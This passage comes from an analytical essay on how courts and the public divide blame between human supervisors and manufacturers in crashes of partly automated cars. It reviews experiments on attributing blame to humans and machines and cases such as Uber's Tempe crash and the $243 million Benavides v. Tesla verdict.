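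A simpler approach is to hold one party responsible unless there is proof that the other was negligent. Carmakers would choose the supervisor, who would bear the loss unless someone showed that the manufacturer had, for example, misled buyers or failed to monitor drivers. We could equally choose the manufacturer, since its system does the driving. It would then bear the loss unless it proved that the supervisor had been looking away. Either rule would be easy to apply but would sacrifice some accuracy.

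If everyone knows the facts of the crash in the worked example, both starting points can lead to the same division, because the phone would count against the supervisor and poor testing or monitoring would count against the manufacturer. The choice of starting point matters when evidence is missing. A family or a supervisor would struggle to prove what the manufacturer knew from its tests, whereas the manufacturer decides whether the car has a camera that records where the supervisor is looking. This is a good reason to start with the manufacturer, but doing so would also give manufacturers a reason to record everything people do in their cars.

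## Checking the division against known biases in blame

Dividing a loss by fault, with or without a cap, requires someone to judge how serious each party's fault was. That judgement may depend on things that should not matter, such as whether a driver is a person or a machine. Psychologists test for such biases by giving different groups of people vignettes, short invented stories that differ in one detail, and comparing their responses. Some of these experiments suggest that people judge automation leniently when a human has also made a mistake, while others suggest that people judge automation more harshly than a human who did the same thing.

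### When the human and the machine both err

*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, by Awad, Levine and colleagues, reports five studies run in the United States. In Study 1, 786 online participants read about a car with a primary and a secondary driver, each either human or machine. Every participant read about one missed intervention and one bad intervention, and rated from 0 to 100 how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the pedestrian's death. The researchers combined the two ratings.

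In missed interventions, people rated humans about 17 points higher than machines, mainly because machines received lower ratings when paired with a human. When machines filled both roles, they received an average of 68.0. A machine that drove under human supervision received 57.2, and one that supervised a human driver received 53.4, although it had behaved in the same way. The same pattern appeared in Study 2, which used cars with a single driver for comparison. A machine received 75.6 when driving alone, 59.5 when driving under human supervision, and 48.5 when supervising a human driver.

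The size of the gap varied a lot between the five studies.

| Study | Participants | Type of story | Extra blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Plain description | 16.9 points |
| 2 | 382 | Plain description | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 389 | Dilemma between killing five people and killing one | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | Mock news article | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000, representative of the US population | Mock news article | 2.6 points |

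Studies 4 and 5 used the same articles, so the fall from 10.7 to 2.6 points probably reflects differences in who took part. Study 5 is the best guide to what American jurors might think, and its gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance. In 33 of the 40 demographic subgroups, people blamed the human more. The result for dilemmas is the least certain. Awad, Levine and colleagues first reported it in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), where they found no reliable difference. They later dropped the ratings of the car's programmer from the analysis.

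These ratings are not shares, because people could give both drivers 100. Dividing one rating by the total still gives a rough idea of what the gap might be worth in money. In Study 2, the statistical model gives a human supervisor 68.1 and the machine driving the car 57.4, so the supervisor's share would be

68.1 ÷ (68.1 + 57.4) = 0.54, or 54%

In Study 5, the ratings are 69.9 and 65.9, so the supervisor's share is 51%. If the two errors in the example crash were equally serious and the hypothetical loss was 1 million euros, the supervisor would pay about 43,000 euros too much using the first set of ratings and about 15,000 euros too much using the ratings from Study 5.

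People did not consistently blame whoever had the last chance to act. In Study 2, the secondary driver received about 7 points less blame than the primary driver, and in the other four studies the difference was less than 2 points in either direction. Popular judgement therefore gives little support to the principle that the last party able to prevent the harm should bear it.

In bad interventions, people mostly blamed whoever had made the mistake. According to the model for Study 1, a secondary driver who steered into the pedestrian received about 83 points of blame if it was a machine and 85 if it was a human, while a driver who had been on the right course received about 20. People are therefore not lenient towards machines in general. In the variant of the worked crash, most people would blame the supervisor who grabbed the wheel, and they would blame an emergency system that did the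 same almost as much.

Awad and colleagues do not know why people blame the machine less when the human also makes a mistake. Participants had rated humans and machines as about equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain it. One possibility is that people find a voluntary human choice a better explanation of a death than a physical process, so they blame the machine more when no human choice contributed to the crash.

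### When the driver could do little to prevent the crash

These stories left out whether the human could have acted in time. Dutch researchers added this information in an experiment with 250 participants, each of whom read one of five stories. In each story, a partly automated car had been driving itself for a long time when an emergency arose. The car prompted the driver to take over, the driver didn't, and the car crashed. The driver had either been paying attention or been distracted by the car's entertainment system or a wandering mind, for a few seconds or several minutes.

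Participants rated distracted drivers about 31 points lower for awareness of the situation, and the less aware they thought a driver was, the less able they thought the driver was to take control. But the driver's ability had no measurable effect on how responsible they held the driver. They rated distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, and it made no difference whether the drivers had been using the entertainment system or thinking about dinner. In every version, participants held the driver far more responsible than the car or its manufacturer.

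Part of this pattern is defensible, since drivers who choose to use an entertainment system have caused their own inability to take over. Blaming people just as much when their minds wander is harder to defend. The question of how far each party was "responsible" was also broad, and someone who took it to be about the driver's role could consistently say that the driver had a duty to take over but was unable to do so. The result may not apply when a car fails without warning, since the cars in these stories had signalled for help.

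Few participants mentioned human limits such as slow reactions, and those who did assigned the driver less responsibility. Most participants had little or no experience with partly automated cars. They might have judged differently if the researchers had told them how monitoring a reliable machine weakens attention, but the experiment did not test this.

Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which human operators take a disproportionate share of the blame for failures of an automated system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone collapses in a collision to protect the people inside, an operator who takes the blame protects the reputation of the system and the company behind it. For example, after a driver died in a Tesla on Autopilot in 2016, rumours spread that he had been watching a Harry Potter film, but Awad and colleagues point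 out that investigators found no evidence for this.

The clearest case of a moral crumple zone would be a supervisor who watched the road throughout, could not brake in time and still took most of the blame. Heavy blame alone is not enough, because an operator may deserve some of it, as the supervisor in the worked crash does.

A survey of Japanese fire service staff may show the same pattern. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, 34 people at one fire station imagined serving on an ambulance that drove itself, with no need for anyone to use the wheel or pedals, and chose who would be primarily responsible for a crash.

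| Primarily responsible | Ordinary driving | Emergency driving |
|---|---|---|
| The crew on board | 21 | 19 |
| The automated system or its manufacturer | 8 | 9 |
| The fire department | 5 | 6 |

The 18 people who chose the crew both times assigned them about 85% of the responsibility on average. These respondents would be the crew themselves, so they were not shifting the blame onto strangers. But they were not told how the crash happened or whether the crew could have intervened, and the survey used the term "operational responsibility" without defining it. They may have been describing a professional duty rather than saying who deserves blame. One respondent would refuse to switch the automation on if drivers might be held responsible for crashes it caused.

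The public seems to judge differently when a car clearly needs no driver. In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people assigned little blame to the users of fully autonomous vehicles and a lot to manufacturers and the government. But the ambulance survey cites research in which people held the occupants of such vehicles partly responsible, on the grounds that the occupants should have foreseen that the vehicle might cause harm.

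### When people judge automation more harshly

Judges have shown the opposite tendency. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave 967 judges, nearly all in the United States, a case in which a taxi had hit a pedestrian. Glare from a mirrored building had misled either a human driver or the sensors of a self-driving taxi with nobody at the wheel. The same company owned both kinds of taxi, and the judges read that both had similar accident rates.

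In the first of two experiments, the pedestrian had been jaywalking and glanced at her phone. Judges assigned 52% of the fault to the self-driving taxi and 43% to the human driver. The pedestrian could recover damages only if the taxi bore at least half of the fault. Under that rule, 67% of the judges who read about the self-driving taxi would have awarded her something, compared with 51% of those who read about the human driver.

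In the second experiment, the company had accepted full liability, and the judges only had to set damages for pain and suffering. They awarded an average of $330,000 when the taxi was self-driving and $256,000 when a human drove it, for identical injuries. The median award was $100,000 in both versions. In the self-driving version, 6% of the judges awarded nothing, compared with 13% in the other. More than a fifth of the judges gave no figure at all, many because they thought they had too little information.

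Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, tested whether people make allowances for what is hard for machines. In two studies, with 198 and 317 participants, each person read several stories in which either a human or a machine made a driving mistake. People blamed both less in complex situations than in simple ones. They blamed machines more than humans in complex situations and in novel ones, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle. The researchers had expected people to blame machines less than humans in novel situations, because these are harder for machines.

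Participants thought the machine was slightly more likely than a human to make a mistake, so high expectations do not explain this. Franklin and colleagues suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard than they expect them to meet.

People also judge automation harshly in cars that have a human supervisor, if they are told that the automation caused the crash. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) describes experiments, led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University, in which participants assigned more blame and responsibility to the automation and its manufacturer than to a human who had caused the same crash. They also considered the crash more severe when the automation caused it, and thought the victim should receive more compensation. Liu and a colleague call this "blame attribution asymmetry" and think it may come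 from the stronger negative feelings that such crashes arouse. In an earlier field experiment, 300 people rode in a partly automated car and trusted such cars more afterwards, so the asymmetry may shrink as the cars become familiar.

People may blame an automated car even for a crash that another driver caused. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a simulator study in which another car clearly caused a collision. Participants who had been driving themselves blamed the other car, while those who had been using automation blamed the automation. According to *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, this happens because the occupant's lack of control stands out to people, so they imagine how the crash might have gone if the occupant had been in control. That makes the company behind the car seem more liable, even though its car was not at fault.

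People can also assign some responsibility to a machine that isn't driving. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people about a driver approaching a junction in poor visibility while another car had priority. An AI assistant either warned the driver, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, or was switched off. Participants rated how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were each responsible, on a scale from −100 to 100. When a crash followed, the driver's rating was 28 points lower with the assistant on than with it off, and the assistant's was 47 points higher. The driver's rating was still 68 points higher than the assistant's. People gave the assistant much more credit for preventing a crash than blame for failing to prevent one.

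In a follow-up with 194 people, the researchers described the same device without mentioning AI, and participants rated it no more responsible when it was on than when it was off. The driver's responsibility rating fell by 17 points when the device was on, but the researchers did not count this as a reliable change. The evidence that people hold only AI devices responsible is therefore stronger than the evidence that only AI devices reduce the driver's responsibility. Participants held the AI assistant partly responsible even though they described it as a tool.

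### How the results can fit together

The experiments asked people to compare different things.

| Experiment | What people judged | Who received more blame |
|---|---|---|
| Awad and colleagues, missed interventions | A human and a machine that both erred in the same car | The human |
| Awad and colleagues, bad interventions | A human and a machine in the same car, only one of which erred | Whichever erred |
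| Dutch takeover experiment | A driver who did not respond to a request, the car and its manufacturer | The driver |
| Liu's experiments | A crash caused by either the automation or the human | The automation and its manufacturer |
| Franklin and colleagues | One driver, either human or machine | The machine |
| Rachlinski and Wistrich | A taxi with either kind of driver, and a careless pedestrian | The self-driving taxi |

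Most of the conflict disappears once we separate crashes in which a human in the car also erred from those in which only the machine erred. In Study 2, Awad and colleagues found that people blamed a machine heavily when it drove alone and less when a human shared its mistake. An experiment about a driverless taxi is therefore of little use for predicting how people will judge the automation in the worked crash, where the supervisor was looking at a phone.

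Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that the difference arises because people think automation is superior, so a human who overrides it or fails to use it properly seems more at fault. This explanation does not fit the details well, because participants in the earlier experiments rated humans and machines as equally competent, and the gap came mainly from reduced blame for the machine.

Blame also depends on how much people know about the crash. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, told 2,647 people that a taxi had hit another car at a busy junction and injured its driver, without saying what caused the crash. At first, people blamed a self-driving car slightly more than a human taxi driver (64.0 points versus 59.8). They then learned five facts, such as whether the taxi's driver, human or machine, could have foreseen the crash and had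 tried to prevent it. Blame rose overall, but the difference between human and machine disappeared. The initial difference may have come from what people assumed about each kind of driver.

The results also depend on whom people are asked about. In the same experiment, people gave the company behind the self-driving car 68.4 points and the company that employed the human driver only 34.8. Someone who blames an automated car no more than a human driver may still blame the car's company much more than the driver's employer. A study that asks only about the car could miss this, although Awad and colleagues obtained similar ratings for the car and its maker.

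These differences help explain why researchers disagree about how juries will treat manufacturers. Awad and colleagues expect jurors to be too lenient towards them when the human and the car have both erred, which would give companies too little reason to improve their cars. They compare this with the period before the 1960s, when American carmakers largely escaped liability for injuries to people in their cars because people blamed the drivers. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), by contrast, predict that jurors will be particularly harsh on automated vehicles and award larger punitive damages. Both predictions could be right, the first for crashes where the supervisor was negligent and the second for crashes where nobody else is to blame, but real verdicts are better evidence than either prediction.

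### When a popular judgement is a bias

An experiment can show that people respond to a detail, but not whether they should. Calling the response a bias assumes that the detail is irrelevant.

The damages that judges awarded are the closest thing to clear evidence of bias. Compensation for pain and suffering should depend on the injury, and the judges read identical descriptions of the injuries in both versions. This weakens an explanation that Rachlinski and Wistrich considered, that the judges might have imagined a faster impact from the automated car because human drivers often brake at the last moment and automated cars involved in crashes may not.

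The judges' division of fault is harder to classify. A human driver can cause a crash through a moment's inattention, while a software failure may result from months of poor testing. A judge who sees it that way has a reason to assign more fault to the self-driving taxi. However, the case materials did not mention testing, so the judge would be assuming negligence.

Holding machines to a higher standard may be a reasonable norm. A human driver's bad habit affects one car, whereas a software flaw affects every car that runs the software, and the manufacturer can fix it in all of them. Pedestrians also had no say in whether the manufacturer put the cars on the road. People who think this way would probably still hold machines to a higher standard after comparing the two versions of a story. A legislature could adopt their view openly, which would be fairer to manufacturers than leaving it to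 the feelings of individual jurors.

The tendency to blame supervisors can also be evidence of a norm. In the Dutch experiment, people justified their ratings by saying the driver had chosen to use the car, should have supervised it or should have known what the manual required. They were applying the principle that responsibility follows assigned roles. Their agreement is some evidence that the principle matches ordinary expectations, but weaker evidence that it is fair, because manufacturers write the manuals and benefit when people accept them.

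A norm also loses much of its authority if it depends on a factual mistake. People who think that any careful driver can stay alert for hours while a car drives itself will blame a driver who does not. If they changed their minds after learning how vigilance declines, we could learn little about their values from their first judgement. If they still blamed the driver, perhaps because they thought the driver should have switched the automation off, we would have to answer their argument. Participants in these experiments had no chance to reconsider after learning about this decline.

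Some results are hard to justify on any view. In the experiment by Stojilović and colleagues, people blamed an injured driver more when the car that hit them was self-driving (26.3 points) than when it was a taxi driven by a human (20.9), though nothing about the injured driver's conduct explains the difference.

The way the public assigns blame can have harmful effects even when it reflects a sincere norm. Awad and colleagues worry that drivers might learn not to correct a machine's wrong intervention, so that the machine takes the blame. A rule that matched public opinion could then cause more crashes.

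### Checks for a judge or juror

A judge or juror can use the experimenters' method by imagining the same crash with the human and the machine swapped. Everything relevant to fault has to stay the same, including how reliable each driver was, what each could see and how much time each had.

To apply this swap test to the worked crash, suppose a human chauffeur is driving instead of the automation. The chauffeur brakes in time in 99 of 100 such encounters, but not in this one. An instructor with a second brake pedal sits beside the chauffeur, looking at a phone. A juror who assigned 80% of the fault to the supervisor might assign only 60% to the instructor. The juror then needs a reason for the difference of 20 percentage points. The difference might be justified if the supervisor had received clearer warnings than the instructor. The fact that a machine cannot be guilty does not justify it,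 because the manufacturer answers for the machine's share.

Swapping the roles of human and machine can reveal a different problem. Suppose that a human driver fails to notice the pedestrian, and an automatic emergency system also fails to brake. Someone who thinks the driver should bear most of the responsibility should blame the human in this crash and the manufacturer in the original one, while someone who thinks the supervisor should bear most of it should do the reverse. A juror who mainly blames the human in both versions may be doing so because they are human rather than because of what they did. On average, participants in the five American studies mainly blamed the human in both versions.

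The test shows an inconsistency but not which answer is wrong, so a juror could correct it by becoming harsher on the instructor or more lenient towards the supervisor. People who see both versions may also adjust their answers just to look consistent, so it helps to write down the first answer before imagining the second version. Lawyers could avoid this problem by giving each version to a separate mock jury, as researchers do.

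A juror can swap other details in the same way. When Rachlinski and Wistrich named some of the human taxi drivers, judges assigned an average of 39% of the fault to Brad, 43% to DeShawn and 47% to Bonnie. The differences between these averages were not statistically reliable, but 60% of judges assigned at least half of the fault to Bonnie, significantly more than the 43% who did so for Brad. A juror who thinks a female supervisor was careless could ask whether a man who did the same would seem equally careless.

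None of these swaps tests whether the juror has considered what the supervisor could have done. For that, the juror can keep the phone in the story but suppose the pedestrian stepped out half a second before impact. Looking at the phone is just as careless in this version, but it made no difference to the death. If the supervisor's share of the loss stays the same, the juror is punishing the carelessness without asking what it caused. The juror can also replace the phone with a wandering mind, which participants in the Dutch experiment treated no differently from a deliberate distraction.

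Before assigning any shares, the juror should know what each party could foresee, what each could have done and what each tried to do. Effort mattered a lot to participants in the experiment by Stojilović and colleagues. The driver had made no effort to prevent the crash in any of the 14 versions that attracted the most blame. A supervisor's lack of effort is easy to picture, because the phone was in their hand, but the manufacturer's efforts are in test reports and design decisions that the juror will not see unless someone presents them.

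The size of the loss needs a separate check, because judges valued the same injury differently depending on whether a human or a machine was driving. A court could ask someone who doesn't know which was driving to set the damages using only a description of the injury and its effects.

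## How courts and prosecutors have divided responsibility

Courts and prosecutors ask narrower questions than philosophers do. A prosecutor decides whether to charge a particular person or company, and a criminal court finds that defendant guilty or not guilty. A civil jury decides who must pay for a loss, and in many places it must state each party's share as a percentage. The same crash can therefore lead to a criminal conviction for one person and large damages for a company, without anyone deciding how responsible each was overall.

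### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, the Uber test vehicle mentioned earlier killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber employed an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to sit behind the wheel and intervene when necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal accident investigator, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cabin camera footage.

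| Time | Automation | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds before impact | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down, where a phone is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | Reclassifies her several times, discarding the record of her movement each time | Still looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Calculates that a collision is imminent and starts a one-second delay | Looks up about a second before impact |
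| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and begins to slow down | Takes the wheel just before impact |
| 0.7 seconds after impact | Already disengaged | Brakes |

Uber's engineers had added the delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms, and they relied on the operator to act in the meantime. Their software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one, and managers rarely checked the cabin videos.

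In its 2019 report, the NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. This ranking of causes does not divide liability. The NTSB investigates to prevent further accidents, and federal law keeps its conclusions out of civil suits for damages.

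The prosecutor reviewing the case announced in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber as a company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and received three years of supervised probation. Endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of death or injury, whether or not anyone is harmed. The court could therefore punish Vasquez for failing to watch the road without establishing that watching would have saved Herzberg, although the police had concluded that it would.

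The criminal outcome reflects the principle of assigned role, because watching the road was Vasquez's job. It does not show that Uber was blameless, because one person's phone use fits the definition of an offence much more easily than a series of decisions by many engineers and managers. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no civil jury compared its fault with Vasquez's.

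### The Autopilot prosecution in Gardena

Unlike Vasquez, who was a paid test operator, Kevin Aziz Riad was using a car that anyone could buy. In December 2019 his Tesla Model S left a freeway with Autopilot on, ran a red light in Gardena, California, at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing both people in it. Los Angeles County prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. News agencies described the case as probably the first felony prosecution in the United States of a driver using a widely available partly automated system.

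At a hearing in 2022, a Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors indicated a hand on the steering wheel. Crash data showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the collision. A police officer described the signs warning that the freeway was about to end. The judge found enough evidence for a trial, but the driver pleaded no contest and received probation in 2023.

Prosecutors did not charge Tesla. The case again followed the principle of assigned role. The driver's duty was to control the car, so having a hand on the wheel was no defence. But a driver can be guilty even if the manufacturer was also badly at fault, so a criminal court can convict the driver without deciding how much the manufacturer contributed.

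### How comparative fault turns blame into payments

Civil courts have to compare the parties' fault. Under comparative fault, a jury first determines the total loss and then assigns each responsible party a percentage of the fault, with the percentages adding up to 100.

How much a party pays also depends on whether liability is several or joint and several. Suppose a jury in the example crash assigned 67% of the fault for the hypothetical 1 million euro loss to the supervisor and 33% to the manufacturer. With several liability, the manufacturer would pay 330,000 euros, and the family would go without the other 670,000 if the supervisor had no money or insurance. With joint and several liability, the family could collect the full million from the manufacturer, which would then have to recover the supervisor's share from the supervisor. Florida generally uses several liability.

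A jury can also assign fault to someone who is not on trial, so a manufacturer can still argue that a driver who has already settled bears most of the fault. If the jury agrees, the injured people cannot collect the driver's share from the manufacturer, even if the driver settled for much less.

### The crash behind Benavides v. Tesla

The best-documented division of responsibility so far concerns a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

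The main facts were undisputed before the trial, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot's cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator to go faster. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard warned him that cruise control would not brake. The car kept steering and detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and gave only a visual alert.

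McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, the car covers that distance in about 11 seconds, more than twice the 5 seconds in the worked example of a crash. He also knew that the car would not stop for stop signs and that driving safely was his job. Yet he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid hitting a parked car.

According to the car's records, McGee had also received 23 "strikeouts" in the three months he had owned it, each time being locked out of Autopilot for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. On the last trip, he had already received one strikeout and was one warning chime away from another. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access to Autopilot.

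### The arguments about defect and cause

Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla, claiming that the car's design was defective and its warnings inadequate. They identified three design defects:

- Drivers could switch on Autopilot on roads for which Tesla had not designed it.
- The car checked for hands on the wheel but did not monitor drivers' attention well enough.
- The car did not brake for obstacles outside its lane.

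Tesla wrote in its manual that its steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane rural road. The plaintiffs pointed out that General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to suitable roads, and that the NTSB had recommended such limits in 2017.

Tesla (2025), in a motion filed after the trial, replied that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented it. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with other business groups to support Tesla's appeal, adds that braking for obstacles outside the lane could make a car stop for things that aren't there and cause a collision from behind. This is a reasonable objection to the third alleged defect, but it does not apply to limiting where Autopilot works or locking out a driver who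 repeatedly ignores warnings.

The plaintiffs had a harder time proving causation. Their own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign in ordinary cars. But one expert, Mary Cummings, thought that the stricter lockouts Tesla introduced in its 2023 recall would probably have suspended him from using Autopilot that day.

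Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida allowed a jury to decide both claims. The court explained that under Florida law, a defect doesn't have to be the only cause or even the main one, but it must more likely than not have been a substantial factor. The claim fails if the probabilities are evenly balanced.

With the invented catch rates, there is a 62.5% chance that watching would have saved the pedestrian, so a court using the Florida test could treat the supervisor's inattention as a cause and apply the full percentage of fault. If the chance were only 37.5%, the court would have to find that the inattention was not a cause. The cap on the supervisor's share considered earlier would reduce the payment gradually, but under the Florida test, a small change in the estimate that crosses the threshold can determine whether the supervisor pays the full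 share or nothing.

Judge Bloom rejected a claim that Tesla had negligently misrepresented what Autopilot could do, because the victims had not relied on anything Tesla said. She also considered McGee's failure to read the manual. In Florida, such a failure usually defeats a claim that the manual's warnings were inadequate, but the plaintiffs had evidence that the manual was hard to find on the car's touchscreen. A manufacturer may therefore be unable to rely on a warning if its design kept the driver from reading it.

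### From 33% to $243 million

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette Law School's faculty blog reported. It valued the losses at $129 million, of which $70 million was for Angulo's injuries and the remaining $59 million for Benavides's death. Tesla's share of the compensation was

0.33 × $129 million = $42.57 million

Insurance Journal (2026) gives the two parts as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, for a total of $242.57 million, usually rounded to $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

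The jury's division mainly reflects degree of fault. It is also strong evidence against the principle that the last party able to act bears the whole loss. The jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla, even though both sides accepted that McGee was better able than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. The jury also rejected the carmakers' view that the driver's assigned role makes the driver fully responsible.

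One verdict is a poor guide to the right percentage in other cases, though. We don't know which design defect persuaded the jurors or why they chose 33%. McGee had also overridden the car's speed limit, whereas the supervisor in the worked example only looked away. A jury might assign that supervisor less than 67% if the manufacturer had been as careless as these jurors thought Tesla was, or more if the manufacturer had monitored its customers properly.

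### Why the percentage does not reduce punitive damages

Tesla owes all of the $200 million in punitive damages, although the jury found it only one-third at fault. Compensatory damages are divided by fault because they cover a loss that two parties helped to cause, but punitive damages are meant to punish one party for its own conduct and deter others.

Florida sets a much higher standard for punitive damages than for compensatory damages. According to Tesla's motion, the plaintiffs needed clear and convincing evidence of a disregard for human life comparable to manslaughter. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had known since 2016 that drivers were misusing Autopilot but left the system unchanged while collecting data and making money. Tesla answered that it had met industry standards and repeatedly warned drivers. It also cited *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeal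 court refused to allow punitive damages on what Tesla considers essentially the same evidence.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla this heavily has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This is not convincing as a general argument, because percentages of responsibility only compare the parties with each other. An extremely reckless driver can reduce a manufacturer's share without making the manufacturer's conduct any better, so whether Tesla's conduct was bad enough to punish has to be decided separately.

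The percentage matters more for the size of the punishment. Courts compare punitive damages with compensation, and the $200 million in punitive damages is 4.7 times Tesla's share of the compensation but only about 1.6 times the whole loss. Florida also caps punitive damages at three times the compensation, so the award is well below the cap if the whole loss counts, but far above it if only Tesla's share does. Tesla argues that using the whole loss would punish it for harm that the jury attributed to McGee. Someone who agrees with Zimmerman that responsibility is not a fixed quantity could reply that Tesla helped to cause all of the harm, and that McGee's fault doesn't reduce Tesla's.

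### The appeal

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), she wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit.

Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to remove the punitive damages or at least reduce them to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. They argue that excessive punishment deters useful innovation. The table shows what Tesla would pay under the main options if its share of the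 compensation remained $42.57 million.

| Possible result | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict stands | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Cap of three times Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Limit equal to Tesla's share, as Tesla requests | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | 0 | $42.6 million |
| Judgment for Tesla | 0 | 0 |

Tesla also wants the court to reduce the compensation, arguing that the jury awarded $20 million more than the plaintiffs requested. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated on 9 July 2026, lists the appeal as pending.

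### Two settlements in 2026

Most such disputes never reach a verdict. Tesla could have avoided this one, but it rejected a $60 million settlement offer (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). In 2026 it settled two other cases in which either the driver or the automation might have prevented a death.

The Arizona case began in 2023, when a Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving, a more capable driver-assistance system than Autopilot, hit and killed Johna Story, 71. She had got out of her car on a highway to help direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun glare. Her daughter sued both Tesla and the driver. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that the parties did not disclose the terms of the settlement.

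A trial might have tested how to divide responsibility when the same conditions impair both the driver and the car. The glare had already caused human drivers to crash, which could partly excuse the Tesla's driver. The glare could also count against Tesla, if the company should have made the car detect that its cameras could not see and warn the driver in time. The US road safety regulator is investigating that possible defect. Its findings may show whether the technology is unsafe, but not what this driver could have done.

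The California case concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in February 2023 when his Tesla Model S hit a fire truck parked across a highway with its emergency lights flashing. His brother, a passenger, was seriously injured. According to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case*, Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes, and vehicle data indicated that Mendoza had generally kept contact with the steering wheel. Tesla settled with the family less than two months before the trial was due to begin on 26 October 2026.

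Unlike the victims in Key Largo, who were bystanders, the person who died in this case was the supervisor, so any fault a jury assigned to him would have reduced what his family could recover. The family could also argue that Tesla had misled the driver himself. The judge had called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading", but ruled only that the family's misrepresentation claims could continue. Because the case settled, no jury will decide whether the name misled this driver or contributed to the crash.

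A settlement can spare a family years of litigation, but it produces no percentages of fault, no findings about defects and no precedent. The amount is weak evidence of fault, because companies also pay to avoid legal costs, publicity and the risk of a large verdict. If manufacturers settle the cases they expect to lose, the remaining verdicts will make juries seem more favourable to manufacturers than they would be across all crashes.

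### The driver's foot in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and crashed through the front wall of a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system had been on. Less than a week later, her family sued both him and Tesla (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*).

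The NTSB has since found that the driver "overrode" Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The crash therefore looks less like the worked crash, in which the supervisor failed to intervene, and more like the variant in which the supervisor overrides the car. If Autopilot would otherwise have kept the car on the road, overriding it was a bad intervention, and most of the principles would assign the main share of responsibility to the driver.

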